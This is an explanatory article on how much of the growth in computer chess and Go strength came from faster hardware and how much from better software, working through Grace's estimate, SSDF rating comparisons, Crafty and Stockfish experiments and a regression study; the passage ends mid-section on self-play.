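# Hardware and software in the progress of computer chess and Go: Grace's estimate and later tests

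## How is a program's strength measured, and how can its growth be split?

A chess or Go engine is a program that chooses moves by searching ahead and judging the positions it reaches. Alan Turing published the first program able to play a full game of chess in 1951, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Progress was mostly gradual, and testers recorded it in ratings. *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020), a Swedish list, rates Genius 3 on a 90 MHz Pentium, a combination from the mid-1990s, at 2313 points and Stockfish 11 on an eight-core processor at 3558. Both the program and the computer changed, so we can't tell from these two ratings alone how much of the 1,245-point gain came from faster machines and how much from better programs.

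In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Katja Grace concluded that hardware accounted for roughly half of the progress in both chess and Go. She wanted to know how fast AI software might improve. She reasoned that if the smartest minds are one day software, their intelligence could grow as quickly as their algorithms improve, and that the history of existing algorithms gives some idea of that pace. James Constance, in *Strength improvements due to software rather than hardware*, asked a computer chess forum how much each had contributed, because his AI lecturer credited hardware with most of the gains.

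### How search turns speed into strength

A classical chess engine has an evaluation function, which gives a position a numerical score. Kenneth Regan lists the usual values in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*: 100 for a pawn, 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, about 500 for a rook and 850 to 1,000 for a queen, with adjustments for factors such as king safety. The score is unreliable on its own because it can favor a position in which a queen has just taken a pawn, even if the opponent can take the queen on the next move.

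The engine makes this correction by searching. It tries each legal move, each reply, and so on down to some depth, and evaluates the positions at the bottom. Then it works back up, taking the highest value wherever it is to move and the lowest wherever the opponent is. Finally, it plays the move with the best value.

A typical chess position offers 30 to 40 moves, so the number of positions grows very fast with depth. With 35 moves per position, a search six levels deep (three moves by each side) ends in about 1.8 billion positions. Engines avoid most of this work with a method called alpha-beta, which skips the remaining replies to a move once one reply shows the move to be bad. At best, this cuts the number of positions to about its square root, here tens of thousands. Regan puts the resulting branching factor, the number by which each further level multiplies the search, at about 6. Later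 programs brought it below 2, mainly by searching unpromising moves less deeply, at the risk of missing a good one.

This gives a simple rule for the value of speed. If the branching factor is b, a computer s times as fast can search

log(s) / log(b)

levels deeper in the same time. With b = 6, which fits an estimate by David Levy and Monty Newborn that Grace cites, a sixfold speedup buys one level and a doubling buys 0.39 of a level. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other at different depths and found one extra level worth about 200 rating points, at strengths between 1400 and 2000. A doubling should then bring about 77 points. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, or SSDF, which compared the same programs at different clock speeds, arrived at about 70 in 1995. The agreement is closer than one should expect, since Thompson also found that each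 level added less once programs were above 2000.

The branching factor b is a property of the software, so the effects of hardware and software on progress are hard to separate. A computer a hundred times as fast searches 2.6 levels deeper if b = 6 and 6.6 levels deeper if b = 2. An engine that prunes better therefore gains more depth from the same faster computer, although each extra level may add less to its strength.

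This approach worked poorly in Go for a long time, because players have many more moves to choose from and nobody had a quick evaluation that was good enough. The Go programs of Grace's period instead used playouts, which simulate many continuations of the game, and favored the moves that won most often. A faster computer completes more playouts per move.

### Elo points, Go ranks and rating lists

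The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If one player is rated d points above another, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, and 1/1.316 is 0.76. The stronger player should take about 76 points from a hundred games. Testers run the formula in reverse: they play the games and look for the ratings that best fit the scores. Because only differences enter the formula, one could add 500 points to every rating on a list without changing a single prediction.

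Go players use ranks. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and work down to 1 kyu, after which they become 1 dan and the numbers rise. One rank is roughly equal to one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player places on the board before the game. A 5 kyu player who takes two stones from a 3 kyu player should therefore have an even game. The difference between two ranks is the head start needed to make a game even, whereas Elo ratings are based on the results of games without a head start. A stone isn't worth a fixed number of Elo points, because one extra stone decides more games between strong players than between weak ones.

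The main source for measuring the strength of chess engines is the rating list, a published table compiled from many games on stated hardware. SSDF members played the games for its list at home, usually in 20-game matches at 40 moves in two hours, with a separate computer for each program. The SSDF printed a 95 percent margin of error beside each rating and warned readers not to attach significance to differences of 10 to 20 points.

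Ratings from different lists do not share one scale. Yves De Billoëz (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, noticed that Stockfish 17.1 has almost 3800 points on one list for fast games and 3600 on another for slower ones, and concluded that at least one figure was wrong. John Kominek, who runs his own engine tests, answered that the lists are separate pools with no games between them, and that fast games also spread ratings further apart. His experiments show how far ratings can drift in a badly connected pool. Above a certain amount of computing, he let each of several Stockfish versions play only against itself. Stockfish 10 climbed past 4000 points while later versions levelled off near 3600, although the later versions would beat it easily.

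Ratings on a single list can also shift over time, even when a program's strength hasn't changed. Around 1995 the SSDF rated Genius 3.0 on a 90 MHz Pentium at 2440. In December 2014 it rated the same program on the same machine at 2311. The association had lowered all its computer ratings by 100 points in 2000 because the top ones looked too high beside human ratings, and later games presumably account for the rest of the drop. The testers behind CCRL, another large list, also cut their ratings by 100 points. One of them, Adam Hair, asked readers in *CCRL live lists with 100 Elo reduction* whether the list should drop any comparison with humans and set the top engine's rating at zero.

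Human and engine rating scales seem to differ in the size of a point as well as in level. Larry Kaufman, a developer of the engine Komodo, discussed this with Kai Laskos in *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*. Kaufman estimated that Komodo was about 300 points stronger than older versions of the engine Rybka on engine lists, but only about 200 points stronger in matches against grandmasters. His old rule of thumb for converting engine differences to human ones was to multiply by 75 percent, while Laskos uses 70 percent. These are rough figures from few games. Shrinking all differences by the same percentage would not change the shares of growth credited to hardware and software, but the shares would change if differences shrink more at the top of the scale.

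### The four-way comparison

A curve of the best rating in each year does not show how much of the growth came from hardware and how much from software. For example, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* records one unusual jump on the SSDF list, in 2008. The association had started using a faster test computer just as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead.

One way around this is to assume a value for each doubling of speed, count the doublings, and credit software with the rest of the gain. A member of the forum used this method to answer Constance. He counted seven doublings from a 12 MHz machine of about 1990 to a 1600 MHz processor, worth 350 to 490 points at 50 to 70 points each. He credited better programming with another 600 points and called the division fairly even. The calculation is quick, but it measures hardware progress only by clock speed and depends on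 the assumed value of a doubling.

A better method needs four ratings from one connected pool, for an old and a new engine each tested on an old and a new computer. Comparing the same engine on both computers gives the hardware gain, and comparing both engines on the same computer gives the software gain. The SSDF list suits this method because the association kept testing some engines on its older machines and, as Kominek notes, linked old and new computers through games between them.

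Another member answered Constance by posting the SSDF list of 11 December 2014, which has all four ratings for two versions of the engine Shredder.

| | K6-2, 450 MHz | Athlon, 1200 MHz | Hardware gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shredder 5.32 | 2608 | 2662 | 54 |
| Shredder 7.0 | 2690 | 2765 | 75 |
| Software gain | 82 | 103 | |

The new engine on the new computer is rated 157 points above the old engine on the old computer, enough for an expected score of 71 percent. If the owner upgrades the computer first, the hardware adds 54 points, or 34 percent of the total, and the new engine then adds 103. If the owner upgrades the engine first, it adds 82 points, and the computer then adds 75, or 48 percent. The four ratings give no reason to prefer either order. The two figures for hardware differ by 21 points because Shredder 7.0 gained that much more than Shredder 5.32 from the faster computer. Averaging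 the two orders credits hardware with 41 percent, but splitting the 21 points evenly is a convention.

The 21-point difference may well not be real. Each of the four ratings has a margin of error of about 20 to 25 points, and if the errors are independent, the margin on the difference between the two hardware gains is about 47. Shredder 7.0's hardware gain also varied from list to list. In February 2003, ChessBase's *Shredder tops the computer rankings* (2003) put the program at 2768 on the Athlon and 2697 on the K6-2, a gap of 71 points. In May, ChessBase's *Shredder tops the computer rankings again* (2003) put the gap at 53, almost exactly the hardware gain of the older version. By 2014, after several hundred more games on the slower machine, the gap had widened to 75.

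The labels do not quite match either. The K6-2 entry is labelled "Shredder 7.0 UCI" (UCI is a standard for connecting engines to chess interfaces) and the Athlon entry only "Shredder 7.0". A slightly later build, 7.04 UCI, is rated 30 points above 7.0 on the Athlon, so a small difference between builds could matter. The computers also differed in memory, which doubled from 128 to 256 megabytes (hardware log in Sandin and Haworth, *The SSDF rating list, 2019-07*, 2019). This was probably a minor factor, because the SSDF quotes an estimate of about 7 points for doubling the table in which an engine stores positions it has already searched.

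The choice of engine matters more than any of this. The 2014 list has fifteen engine versions on both machines, including the two Shredders. Their hardware gains range from 48 points for Chess Tiger 15.0 to 135 for Gandalf 4.32h and average 89, though some of that spread is again error. In *Shredder tops the ratings lists* (2002), Thoralf Karlsson, who managed the SSDF list, allowed 72 points for the same change of machine. If we used the average of 89 instead of Shredder's own figures, hardware would account for 57 percent of the 157 points.

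### Software progress in units of computing power

Besides rating points, progress can also be measured by the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an older engine's computing power must grow for it to match a newer engine. Shredder 5.32 gained 54 points from a clock 2.7 times as fast, or about 38 points per doubling. On the K6-2, it trailed Shredder 7.0 by 82 points. At 38 points per doubling, it would need a computer about 4.4 times as fast to close that gap. At the SSDF's general figure of 70 points per doubling, 2.25 times the speed would be enough. The measure is easy to understand, but any uncertainty about how many points a doubling adds also makes the compute-equivalent gain uncertain.

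Grace describes a more direct case, a 2008 experiment in Go. To start the strong program MoGo and the much weaker FatMan at equal strength, the testers had to give FatMan 1,024 playouts per move and MoGo 64. FatMan therefore needed sixteen times as many playouts, but the ratio in computing power may be larger or smaller, because a playout may not take the same amount of computation in both programs.

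The remaining combination, a new engine on an old computer, gives a measure of what writers about AI call a hardware overhang, in which existing computers could support much stronger performance once better software arrives. The K6-2 could already support play at 2690 while its owners were running Shredder 5.32 at 2608, so the overhang in this small example was 82 points. Experimenters later ran Stockfish at the speed of much older computers to find out how large an overhang may become, which cannot be determined from two versions of one engine released a few years apart.

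## What share do the historical records give to hardware?

Grace had no set of old and new engines that testers had run on old and new computers over several decades. She used the same kind of subtraction as the forum member who answered Constance, but with yearly rates for the best programs:

software gain per year = total gain per year − (gain per doubling × doublings per year)

This method doesn't require knowing which machine each program used. Grace argued that one can often assume the programs ran on state-of-the-art hardware, which improves at a roughly known rate. But any error in the trend, the gain per doubling or the pace of hardware improvement causes an error in the figure for software.

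### The trend in chess and the value of a doubling

The ratings of the top programs on the SSDF list rose fairly smoothly between 1985 and 2007, by about 50 points a year. L. Stephen Coles had earlier calculated a rise of roughly 40 points a year since 1960. Grace used around 50 points a year for the last four decades.

The value of a doubling was much harder to find. The 77 points implied by Thompson's tests with Belle hold only for ratings between 1400 and 2000. The best programs had reached 2000 by about 1980, so most of the progress on the SSDF list took place above that range.

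The tests were also small. Ernst Heinz, who worked on the program DarkThought, summarized the earlier ones in a newsgroup reply to *Suggested chess experiment* (Arsenault, 1999), which proposed a new test of this kind. In the first, published in 1982, versions of Belle one level apart played matches of 20 games, and each level added 246 points on average. A second test, of 300 games, gave 217 points, with hints of smaller gains from a depth of six levels. Heinz considered neither result statistically significant. A score of 15 out of 20 corresponds to a lead of 191 points, but if we ignore draws, the 95 percent range runs from about 40 points to almost 480. Heinz estimated that measuring a difference of 70 points with confidence takes about 500 games.

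Larger experiments in Heinz's summary gave higher values of 156 points per doubling of time for the program TechMate and 109 per doubling of speed for Zugzwang. If speed doubles every two years, even 109 points per doubling would mean that hardware added about 55 points a year, more than the whole trend. These values are probably high partly because each program played against itself. The version that searches deeper finds nearly everything its opponent finds and a little more, an advantage it would not have against a different program.

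Levy and Newborn tried to confirm Thompson's 200 points per level from historical records. Between 1978 and 1989, the best programs' ratings rose 200 points for each level that faster hardware added to the search. Grace objected that this would leave roughly no software progress in those eleven years, which she found implausible.

To show that software does improve, Grace compared engines on equal hardware. The CCRL list rated Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, at 2892 and Rybka 4.1 at 3102, a difference of 210 points (Grace gives 204). Komodo CCT, the top engine on the same number of processors, was 256 points above Rybka 1.1, a gain from software alone of 37 points a year over about seven years. But nearly all of this gain came in one jump in 2008, and Grace warned against applying the rate to earlier decades.

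### The SSDF's new computer in 2008

In the same year, the SSDF moved from a single-core 1.2 GHz Athlon to a four-core 2.4 GHz machine with a 64-bit operating system, just as Deep Rybka 3 took the lead from Rybka 2.3.1. The top rating jumped by the equivalent of four years of normal progress, according to AI Impacts. Grace separated the two causes by looking at CCRL and another list, CEGT. Both also jumped when the new Rybka appeared, though neither had changed computers. The SSDF jump was about 120 points larger than theirs, and programs on the SSDF list gained about the same amount on average at that time. She concluded that the new engine and the new computer had each produced a large jump.

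She then tried to isolate the effect of clock speed within the 120 points. From the CCRL data, she estimated 30 to 60 points for each doubling of processors and about 30 for the 64-bit system. Going from one core to four is two doublings, worth 60 to 120 points. That leaves between −30 and +30 points for the faster clock, though Grace gives the range as 0 to 30. She describes her numbers as close to the folklore of chess forums, which is 60 points for doubling the speed and 40 for doubling the processors. But with those figures and the same 30 points for the 64-bit system, the expected gain would be 170 points, not 120.

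The SSDF later ran Deep Rybka 3 on the old Athlon as well, which allows a more direct split between hardware and software. ChessBase's *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists* reprints a list in which the engine has 3066 points on the Athlon, 141 more than Rybka 2.3.1 on the same machine and 161 fewer than on the new computer. Hardware therefore accounts for 53 percent of the 302-point jump. The comparison is incomplete because the list has no rating for Rybka 2.3.1 on the new computer. Deep Rybka 3's Athlon rating also has a margin of error of about 50 points, and raising or lowering it by that much changes the hardware share to 37 or 70 percent. Other engines gained different amounts from the new computer: 166 points for Fritz 11, 130 for Deep Shredder 11 and 124 for Junior 10.1.

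The list also gives a reason to doubt the assumption of state-of-the-art hardware. Rybka 1.2, a 2006 engine, has 2902 points on the 1.2 GHz Athlon, and Deep Rybka 3, which took the lead in 2008, has 3066 on the same type of machine. The rating rose 164 points in about two years, or roughly 80 a year, without a faster computer. Subtracting a standard allowance for hardware from this gain would attribute progress to hardware that came from software.

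### Working the subtraction

Grace wrote that the estimates for chess were very noisy but consistent with hardware being responsible for about half of the progress. She didn't publish a calculation subtracting hardware's contribution from the total. The table combines three of her values for the points gained per doubling of speed with a trend of 50 points a year, assuming that computers double in speed every 18 or 24 months.

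| Gain per doubling | Hardware gain per year, 18 months | Hardware gain per year, 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (top of Grace's range for the 2008 change) | 20 points, 40% | 15 points, 30% |
| 60 (forum folklore) | 40 points, 80% | 30 points, 60% |
| 77 (Belle) | 52 points, 103% | 39 points, 77% |

Hardware would account for exactly half of the progress if each doubling added 37.5 points at the faster pace or 50 at the slower one. Both values fall between Grace's own estimate and the folklore. "About half" is therefore a reasonable middle value, but her evidence would also allow a third or three quarters.

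### Stones and playouts in Go

For Go, Grace put total progress at about one stone a year over three decades. One source was the Ing Cup, a computer tournament that ran until 2000, whose winner could challenge strong young players of about 6 dan for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. The record improved by a bit less than a stone a year, but unevenly. The handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and did not change in another three. Data on the computers used is not readily available. Later programs played against people on the KGS server, where Zen19 gained close to one dan a year from 2009. Programs on KGS could use any computer, and their owners tended to choose more impressive ones for important tournaments, so we don't know how much hardware contributed to this trend either.

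The value of a doubling came from experiments that varied the number of playouts. Baudiš and Gailly (2012), in *PACHI*, gave their program Pachi between 15,625 and 8 million playouts per move against an opponent, Fuego, that always had 550,000. Each doubling added about 100 Elo points in the middle of the range and about 50 at the top. MoGo and FatMan, the two programs in the 2008 experiment, also gained about 100 points per doubling, with diminishing gains.

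Subtracting these gains from the trend requires converting Elo points to stones. Grace gives no conversion, but Baudiš and Gailly found that one handicap stone was worth about 70 Elo points against Fuego. At that rate, a doubling worth 100 points is worth 1.4 stones. With doublings every 18 to 24 months, hardware would add 0.7 to 0.95 stones a year, which is most of the trend. At 50 points per doubling, it would add 0.36 to 0.48 stones a year. Grace's estimate of around half therefore fits the smaller gains at the top of Pachi's range, not the 100 points in the middle.

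The conversion is shaky because it comes from one pair of programs, and Baudiš and Gailly expected a stone to be worth more in self-play. Self-play inflates the measured gain from hardware even more. Going from one processor core to two gained Pachi 380 points against itself but only 150 against Fuego. The 2008 experiment included different opponents, but it used a small 9×9 board, whereas the trend of a stone a year comes from the full 19×19 board.

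Board size makes a large difference to the value of doubling the playouts. In *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010) matched MoGo against a copy of itself with half as many playouts. As the copy's playouts rose from 1,000 to 256,000 per move, the stronger side's score fell from 71 to 61 percent on the small board and from 90.5 to 58.5 percent on the full one. On the full board, the value of a doubling fell from about 390 Elo points to 60. Because the value changes this much, no single figure per doubling can describe three decades of growth.

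More computing did not fix some mistakes. Bourki and colleagues tested MoGo in a position where it had already won a race to capture stones and should have played elsewhere. MoGo played elsewhere every time with 1,000 playouts per move, but only 58 percent of the time with 30,000. Newer software also changed how much a program gained from doubling its computing. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes an open version of DeepMind's self-taught engine AlphaZero, reports a gain of about 200 rating points from doubling the search during play.

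### What "half" refers to

Grace concludes that hardware and software contributed roughly equally to progress in chess and Go. She writes in her abstract, which covers all six fields in her survey, that gains from algorithms were "fifty to one hundred percent as large" as those from hardware. If hardware adds 100 points and software 50, software has contributed a third of the total, so this range gives software between a third and a half of the progress, and hardware between a half and two thirds. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the range "with low confidence" and adds that the organisation had not examined the topic carefully itself.

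Grace was cautious too, and called her survey a collection of first glances. She warned that people tend to report on problems where progress is fast, and that easily measured qualities may improve faster than others. She trusted competitions more than examples picked afterwards. Chess and Go do fairly well by this standard because testers published ratings regardless of who was winning. The larger uncertainty in both games is how to divide the total improvement between hardware and software.

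### Fitting a line to the whole record

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, estimated the value of computing power from the historical record itself. They collected chess programs from 1957 to 2019, took the number of positions each searched per second as its computing power, and fitted a straight line:

Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log10(computing power)

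In chess, each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points, or 73 per doubling. The Go analysis used arithmetic operations per second as the measure of computing power and converted the programs' ranks to Elo with the European Go Federation's scale. The gain per tenfold increase was almost the same as in chess.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the regression | 31 | 104 |
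| Elo points per tenfold computing power | 242 | 246 |
| R² | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Yearly growth in log10 of computing power | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Slope × growth, points per year | 34 | 74 |
| Total trend, points per year | 37.6 | 84 |
| Slope × growth as a share of the trend | 90% | 88% |

Thompson and colleagues treat R² as a measure of how much computing power contributed, which in chess would leave 12 percent for everything else, including better algorithms. But R² only measures how closely the programs lie to the fitted line. Suppose hardware added 10 points a year and software 40, while computing power grew at a constant rate. Every program would lie on a straight line and R² would be 1, even though hardware had supplied only a fifth of the progress. The low R² in Go shows that programs with similar computing power differed widely in strength, not that hardware supplied 49 percent of the gains.

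Multiplying the slope by the growth in computing power gives a closer estimate of hardware's share of progress, about nine tenths in both games. The Go figure is rougher because the trend of 84 points a year starts in the 1970s, while the data on computing power start in 1990. The growth rate of 0.30 is also rounded; with 0.29, the value in the detailed results, the share is 85 percent. The text describes the growth since 1990 as hundred-billion-fold, but doubling every year would multiply computing power only a few hundred million times by the late 2010s.

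There is a more basic problem with the slope. Software improved during the same years as hardware, so programs with more computing power usually had better algorithms too, and the regression attributes the effect of both to computing power. If both grow steadily,

fitted slope = true slope + software gain per year / yearly growth in log10 of computing power

If software had supplied half of the chess trend, or 18.8 points a year, it would have added 134 points for each tenfold increase in computing power (18.8 / 0.14). A true hardware slope of 108 points per tenfold increase would then look like 242. Multiplying the fitted slope by the growth in computing power gives back nearly the whole trend, whatever the true split. The 90 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that hardware produced most of the improvement. Levy and Newborn's historical check had the same flaw.

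In Go, breakthroughs in software led programmers to use more hardware. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the playout programs, arrived in 2006, and two years later MoGo's developers were running it on supercomputers. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used new software and, Thompson and colleagues estimate, roughly 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue. In chess, the measure of computing power depends partly on software, because a program with faster code or a simpler evaluation searches more positions per second on the same computer.

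Thompson and colleagues defend their causal reading mainly by arguing that engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that more computing improves results. They concede that this may hold less well for chess after 1997, because computers became cheaper and developers may have taken less care to prove that extra computing helped. They also point out that owners spent enormous sums on larger machines, which would make little sense if the machines did not help. Both arguments support the claim that computing power helps, which few would dispute, but neither shows that a tenfold increase adds 242 points. Their conclusion also credits computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it", so their figure for hardware includes part of what Grace would count as software.

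To remove the shared upward trend, Thompson and colleagues also tested whether larger increases in computing power went with larger increases in strength, rather than comparing levels. In Go the slope fell only slightly, to 209 points. In chess it fell to 93 points, with an R² of 0.03. That slope would put hardware's share of the yearly trend in chess at about 35 percent. They note that the test is demanding because programmers may need time to make full use of new hardware. The chess result is also too imprecise to settle much. Its 95 percent range runs from slightly below zero to about 200 points, and the typical error of the fit is 1,767 points, which is implausibly large for changes in rating from one program to the next.

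An independent estimate of the slope comes from the Deep Blue team, who expected 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed when they planned their machine. At that value, hardware would account for about three quarters of the trend of 37.6 points a year, but the estimate was a planning figure for one machine of the 1990s. Measuring the slope directly requires keeping the program fixed and changing only its computing power, as experimenters later did by slowing down Stockfish 8.

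## What happens when new engines run on old computers, and old engines on new ones?

In *Final results* (2010), Robert Hyatt measured how much his engine, Crafty, had gained from hardware and from software over 15 years. To measure the gain from software, he compared Crafty 23.4, his best version at the time, with Crafty 10.18 from 1995. Both played on the same computers against the same opponents, in runs of 30,000 games, and the new version rated 360 points higher.

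Hyatt first estimated how many times hardware speed had doubled. Crafty 10.18 searched 20,000 nodes a second on a 90 MHz Pentium and 30 million on a six-core processor from 2010. Because cores duplicate some of each other's work, he counted each extra core as 0.7 of a core, which reduced the 30 million to 22.5 million. The speedup was therefore about 1,100, which he rounded to ten doublings. He then gave Crafty 10.18 half its normal time, and later a quarter, while its opponents kept all of theirs. The first halving lowered its rating by 76 points and the second by another 88. At about 80 points each, ten doublings add 800 points, or 69 percent of the total.

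Hyatt measured only two of the ten steps. The test machine was about 250 times as fast as the Pentium, he wrote in *old crafty vs new crafty on new hardware*, so the two halvings left Crafty at about 60 times the Pentium's speed. He expected each further halving to weaken Crafty more. He also suspected that the 1995 version would not be as far behind on a 1995 computer. If so, the new version gains more from fast hardware than the old one does, and upgrading the engine first would raise hardware's share above 69 percent.

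A forum member objected that the question was about chess engines in general, not Crafty. Two versions of Crafty had finished third and fourth in a 1996 world championship for microcomputer programs, but by 2010 Crafty trailed Rybka by about 300 points on the rating lists. Hyatt thought the difference was closer to 200 without opening books. Adding 200 to 300 points to the software gain lowers hardware's share to 55 to 59 percent. If doubling computer speed is worth 60 points rather than 80, hardware's share is about half, matching Grace's estimate.

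Hyatt didn't trust either of his totals, but he was fairly confident of the ratio between them. VandeWettering had assumed that programmers' ideas mattered more than hardware, but in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (2014) he accepted that he was probably wrong, at least about Crafty.

### A phone against a desktop computer

Albert Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, tested a claim he had heard from two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, that engines had improved in the previous ten years only because computers were faster. He ran Komodo 8 on a phone against Deep Shredder 10, a top engine of 2006, on a four-core desktop. Komodo took about 50 times as long to search 20 levels deep on the phone as on the desktop. It still won the match 5–1, with four wins and two draws.

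Silver played only six games because he had to enter the moves by hand. A score of 5–1 corresponds to a lead of 280 rating points, but the true lead could be much smaller. If two equal engines draw a third of their games, each has about a 4 percent chance of scoring at least 5–1. The match is therefore decent evidence that Komodo was stronger even on the phone, but six games are too few to show by how much. The engines' single-core ratings, which Silver gives as 3232 for Komodo 8 and 2770 for Deep Shredder 10, suggest a smaller lead. Shredder's fiftyfold speed advantage is 5.6 doublings, or about 340 points at 60 points per doubling, which would leave Komodo about 120 points ahead.

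Several readers doubted that a 2006 program could make good use of a 2014 processor, which has instructions the old program doesn't use. Silver had partly allowed for this problem by passing over Shredder 8, the best engine of 2004, because it could use only one of the four cores. But he measured the factor of 50 with Komodo, and Deep Shredder may have gained less from the desktop. One reader suggested running both engines on the same computer and giving Komodo a fiftieth of the time. This would fix the ratio at exactly 50, although the old engine would still run on a processor that didn't exist when it was written.

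The SSDF had already produced a similar result with more games. In the forum thread *Hardware vs Software*, Uri Blass cited SSDF matches between Rybka 3 on one 1.2 GHz core and two rivals on four 2.4 GHz cores. Rybka beat Deep Shredder 11 by 20–19 and drew 20–20 with Zappa Mexico II. But both rivals were nearly as new as Rybka, so the matches mainly show how far Rybka was ahead of other engines of its day.

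### Stockfish 8 at the speed of old computers

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, tried to find the slowest computer on which a modern engine would still match Kasparov. He limited the number of nodes Stockfish 8 could search and had it play 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and older engines. He then converted nodes into millions of instructions per second, a general measure of processor speed, and looked up when computers of that speed came out.

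Stockfish's rating fell to Kasparov's 2850 at 68 million instructions per second, about the speed of a 100 MHz 486 from 1994. By this estimate, a desktop computer could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him with 480 special chess chips. Hippke put the hardware overhang at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

Instructions per second are an indirect measure of how fast a computer runs a chess engine. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke used speeds that people had measured with Stockfish itself on old machines. To measure how much strength Stockfish loses with less time, he started from Stockfish 8's CCRL rating of 3302 on a 2.4 GHz Athlon, at 40 moves in 15 minutes. That allows 22.5 seconds per move, in which the Athlon searches 17.5 million nodes. He then matched Stockfish against a copy with half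 as much time, subtracted the difference from the rating, and repeated this for a total of twelve halvings. The table shows eight of the thirteen levels, with the speed a computer needs to reach each one at two rates of play.

| Nodes per move | Rating | Nodes per second needed at 22.5 seconds a move | Nodes per second needed at 3 minutes a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | 777,000 | 97,000 |
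| 4.4 million | 3268 | 194,000 | 24,000 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 49,000 | 6,100 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 12,000 | 1,500 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 6,100 | 760 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 3,000 | 380 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 760 | 95 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 190 | 24 |

The first four halvings lowered the rating by 97 points in total, and the last four lowered it by 899. The individual steps are noisy, with three consecutive halvings lowering the rating by 35, 108 and 67 points. Hippke played 100 games for the first step and raised the number to 1,000 for the lower half. With 100 games, even if 70 of them are draws, the margin of error is about 37 points, which is more than the drop from any of the first four halvings. But noise of this size can't explain the ninefold difference between the first four halvings and the last four.

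The shape of the curve also depends on the engine. In a similar experiment that hippke cites, the gain for Houdini 3 dropped below 70 points per doubling at about 4 million nodes per move. For Stockfish 8, this happened at around 1 million.

With the new speeds, hippke moved the date at which Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. PC engines of the time reached that level in about 2006. His figures seem to allow a date earlier than 1997. He lists a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 at 6,200 nodes a second. In 22.5 seconds, that machine searches about 140,000 nodes, which corresponds to a rating of about 2977, well above Kasparov's.

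The date depends even more on thinking time. Kasparov and Deep Blue played at a tournament pace of about three minutes a move, eight times as long as hippke's 22.5 seconds. At that pace the Pentium searches 1.1 million nodes a move and reaches a rating of about 3205. A 33 MHz 386 from 1989, which runs Stockfish at 1,000 nodes a second, rises from about 2550, 300 points below Kasparov, to about 3000, 150 points above him.

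Other errors matter less. Kasparov's 2850 is a human rating and Stockfish's 3302 comes from an engine list, so the scales may differ by 100 points or more. But the curve is steep there, so a shift of 100 points changes the required speed by only about half. Marco Meloni's *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* used a different reference point, the engine Fruit 2.2.1. The SSDF had rated Fruit at 2830 on a 1.2 GHz Athlon, on a scale it had originally matched to games against people. After more than 110,000 games, Meloni found that Stockfish 13 needed fewer than 100,000 nodes per move to beat Fruit. Stockfish 8 reaches 2850 on hippke's curve at about 80,000.

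Hippke warned that his matching of speeds to years could be off by a factor of a few for the older machines. He had to limit the memory, and people who ran Stockfish 8 on very old processors had to recompile it. But a programmer who adapted Stockfish to such a machine could probably make it a few times as fast.

### The reverse test

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, asked for the opposite experiment, running an old engine on a modern computer. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke considered the 1997 version of Fritz, but it doesn't work with current software for running engine matches, so he used Rebel 6, from a series that was among the strongest between 1980 and 2005. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games against a then-current version of Stockfish.

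A score of zero gives only a lower limit on the rating difference. If the games were independent, the draw rate was probably below 0.3 percent, which means that Stockfish was at least 1,130 points stronger. This limit is less certain because the engines played without opening books, so many of the games may have been nearly the same. The usual way to measure such a large difference is to add engines of intermediate strength and sum the differences between successive engines. In the *Hardware vs Software* thread, michiguel compared this to measuring a building one story at a time.

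Hippke also compared engines with a smaller gap between them, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. He found that Stockfish 3 needed 32 times the computing power to match Stockfish 13. Over those eight years, a good desktop processor became about 8 times as fast, going from 10 to 78 million nodes a second. That speedup raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points.

He compared the 189 points with two figures for the gap between the versions, 379 points on the CCRL list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. Since 189 is 50 percent of the first figure and 30 percent of the second, he concluded that computing power explains 30 to 50 percent of progress and algorithms the rest. But both sources compare versions on equal hardware, so their figures measure only the software gain. With the CCRL figure, the total gain is 379 + 189 = 568 points, and hardware's share is 33 percent. With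 the team's figure, the total is 631 + 189 = 820 points, and hardware's share is 23 percent.

Hardware's share can also be calculated without ratings. A factor of 32 is five doublings and a factor of 8 is three, so hardware supplied three of eight doublings, or 38 percent. This is probably the safest of the three figures, because the ratings do not fit together well. The first three doublings gained 189 points, or 63 each. The last two would have to gain 95 each to close the remaining 190 points of the 379-point gap, although each doubling normally helps less than the one before. All of these games were also very fast, at 30 seconds or less per game.

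### Why self-play exaggerates differences

The leads of 379 and 631 points are both between the same two versions of Stockfish. The 379-point lead comes from games against many different engines, and predicts that the stronger version would score 90 percent against the weaker one. The 631-point lead comes from games between Stockfish versions, and predicts a score of 97 percent.

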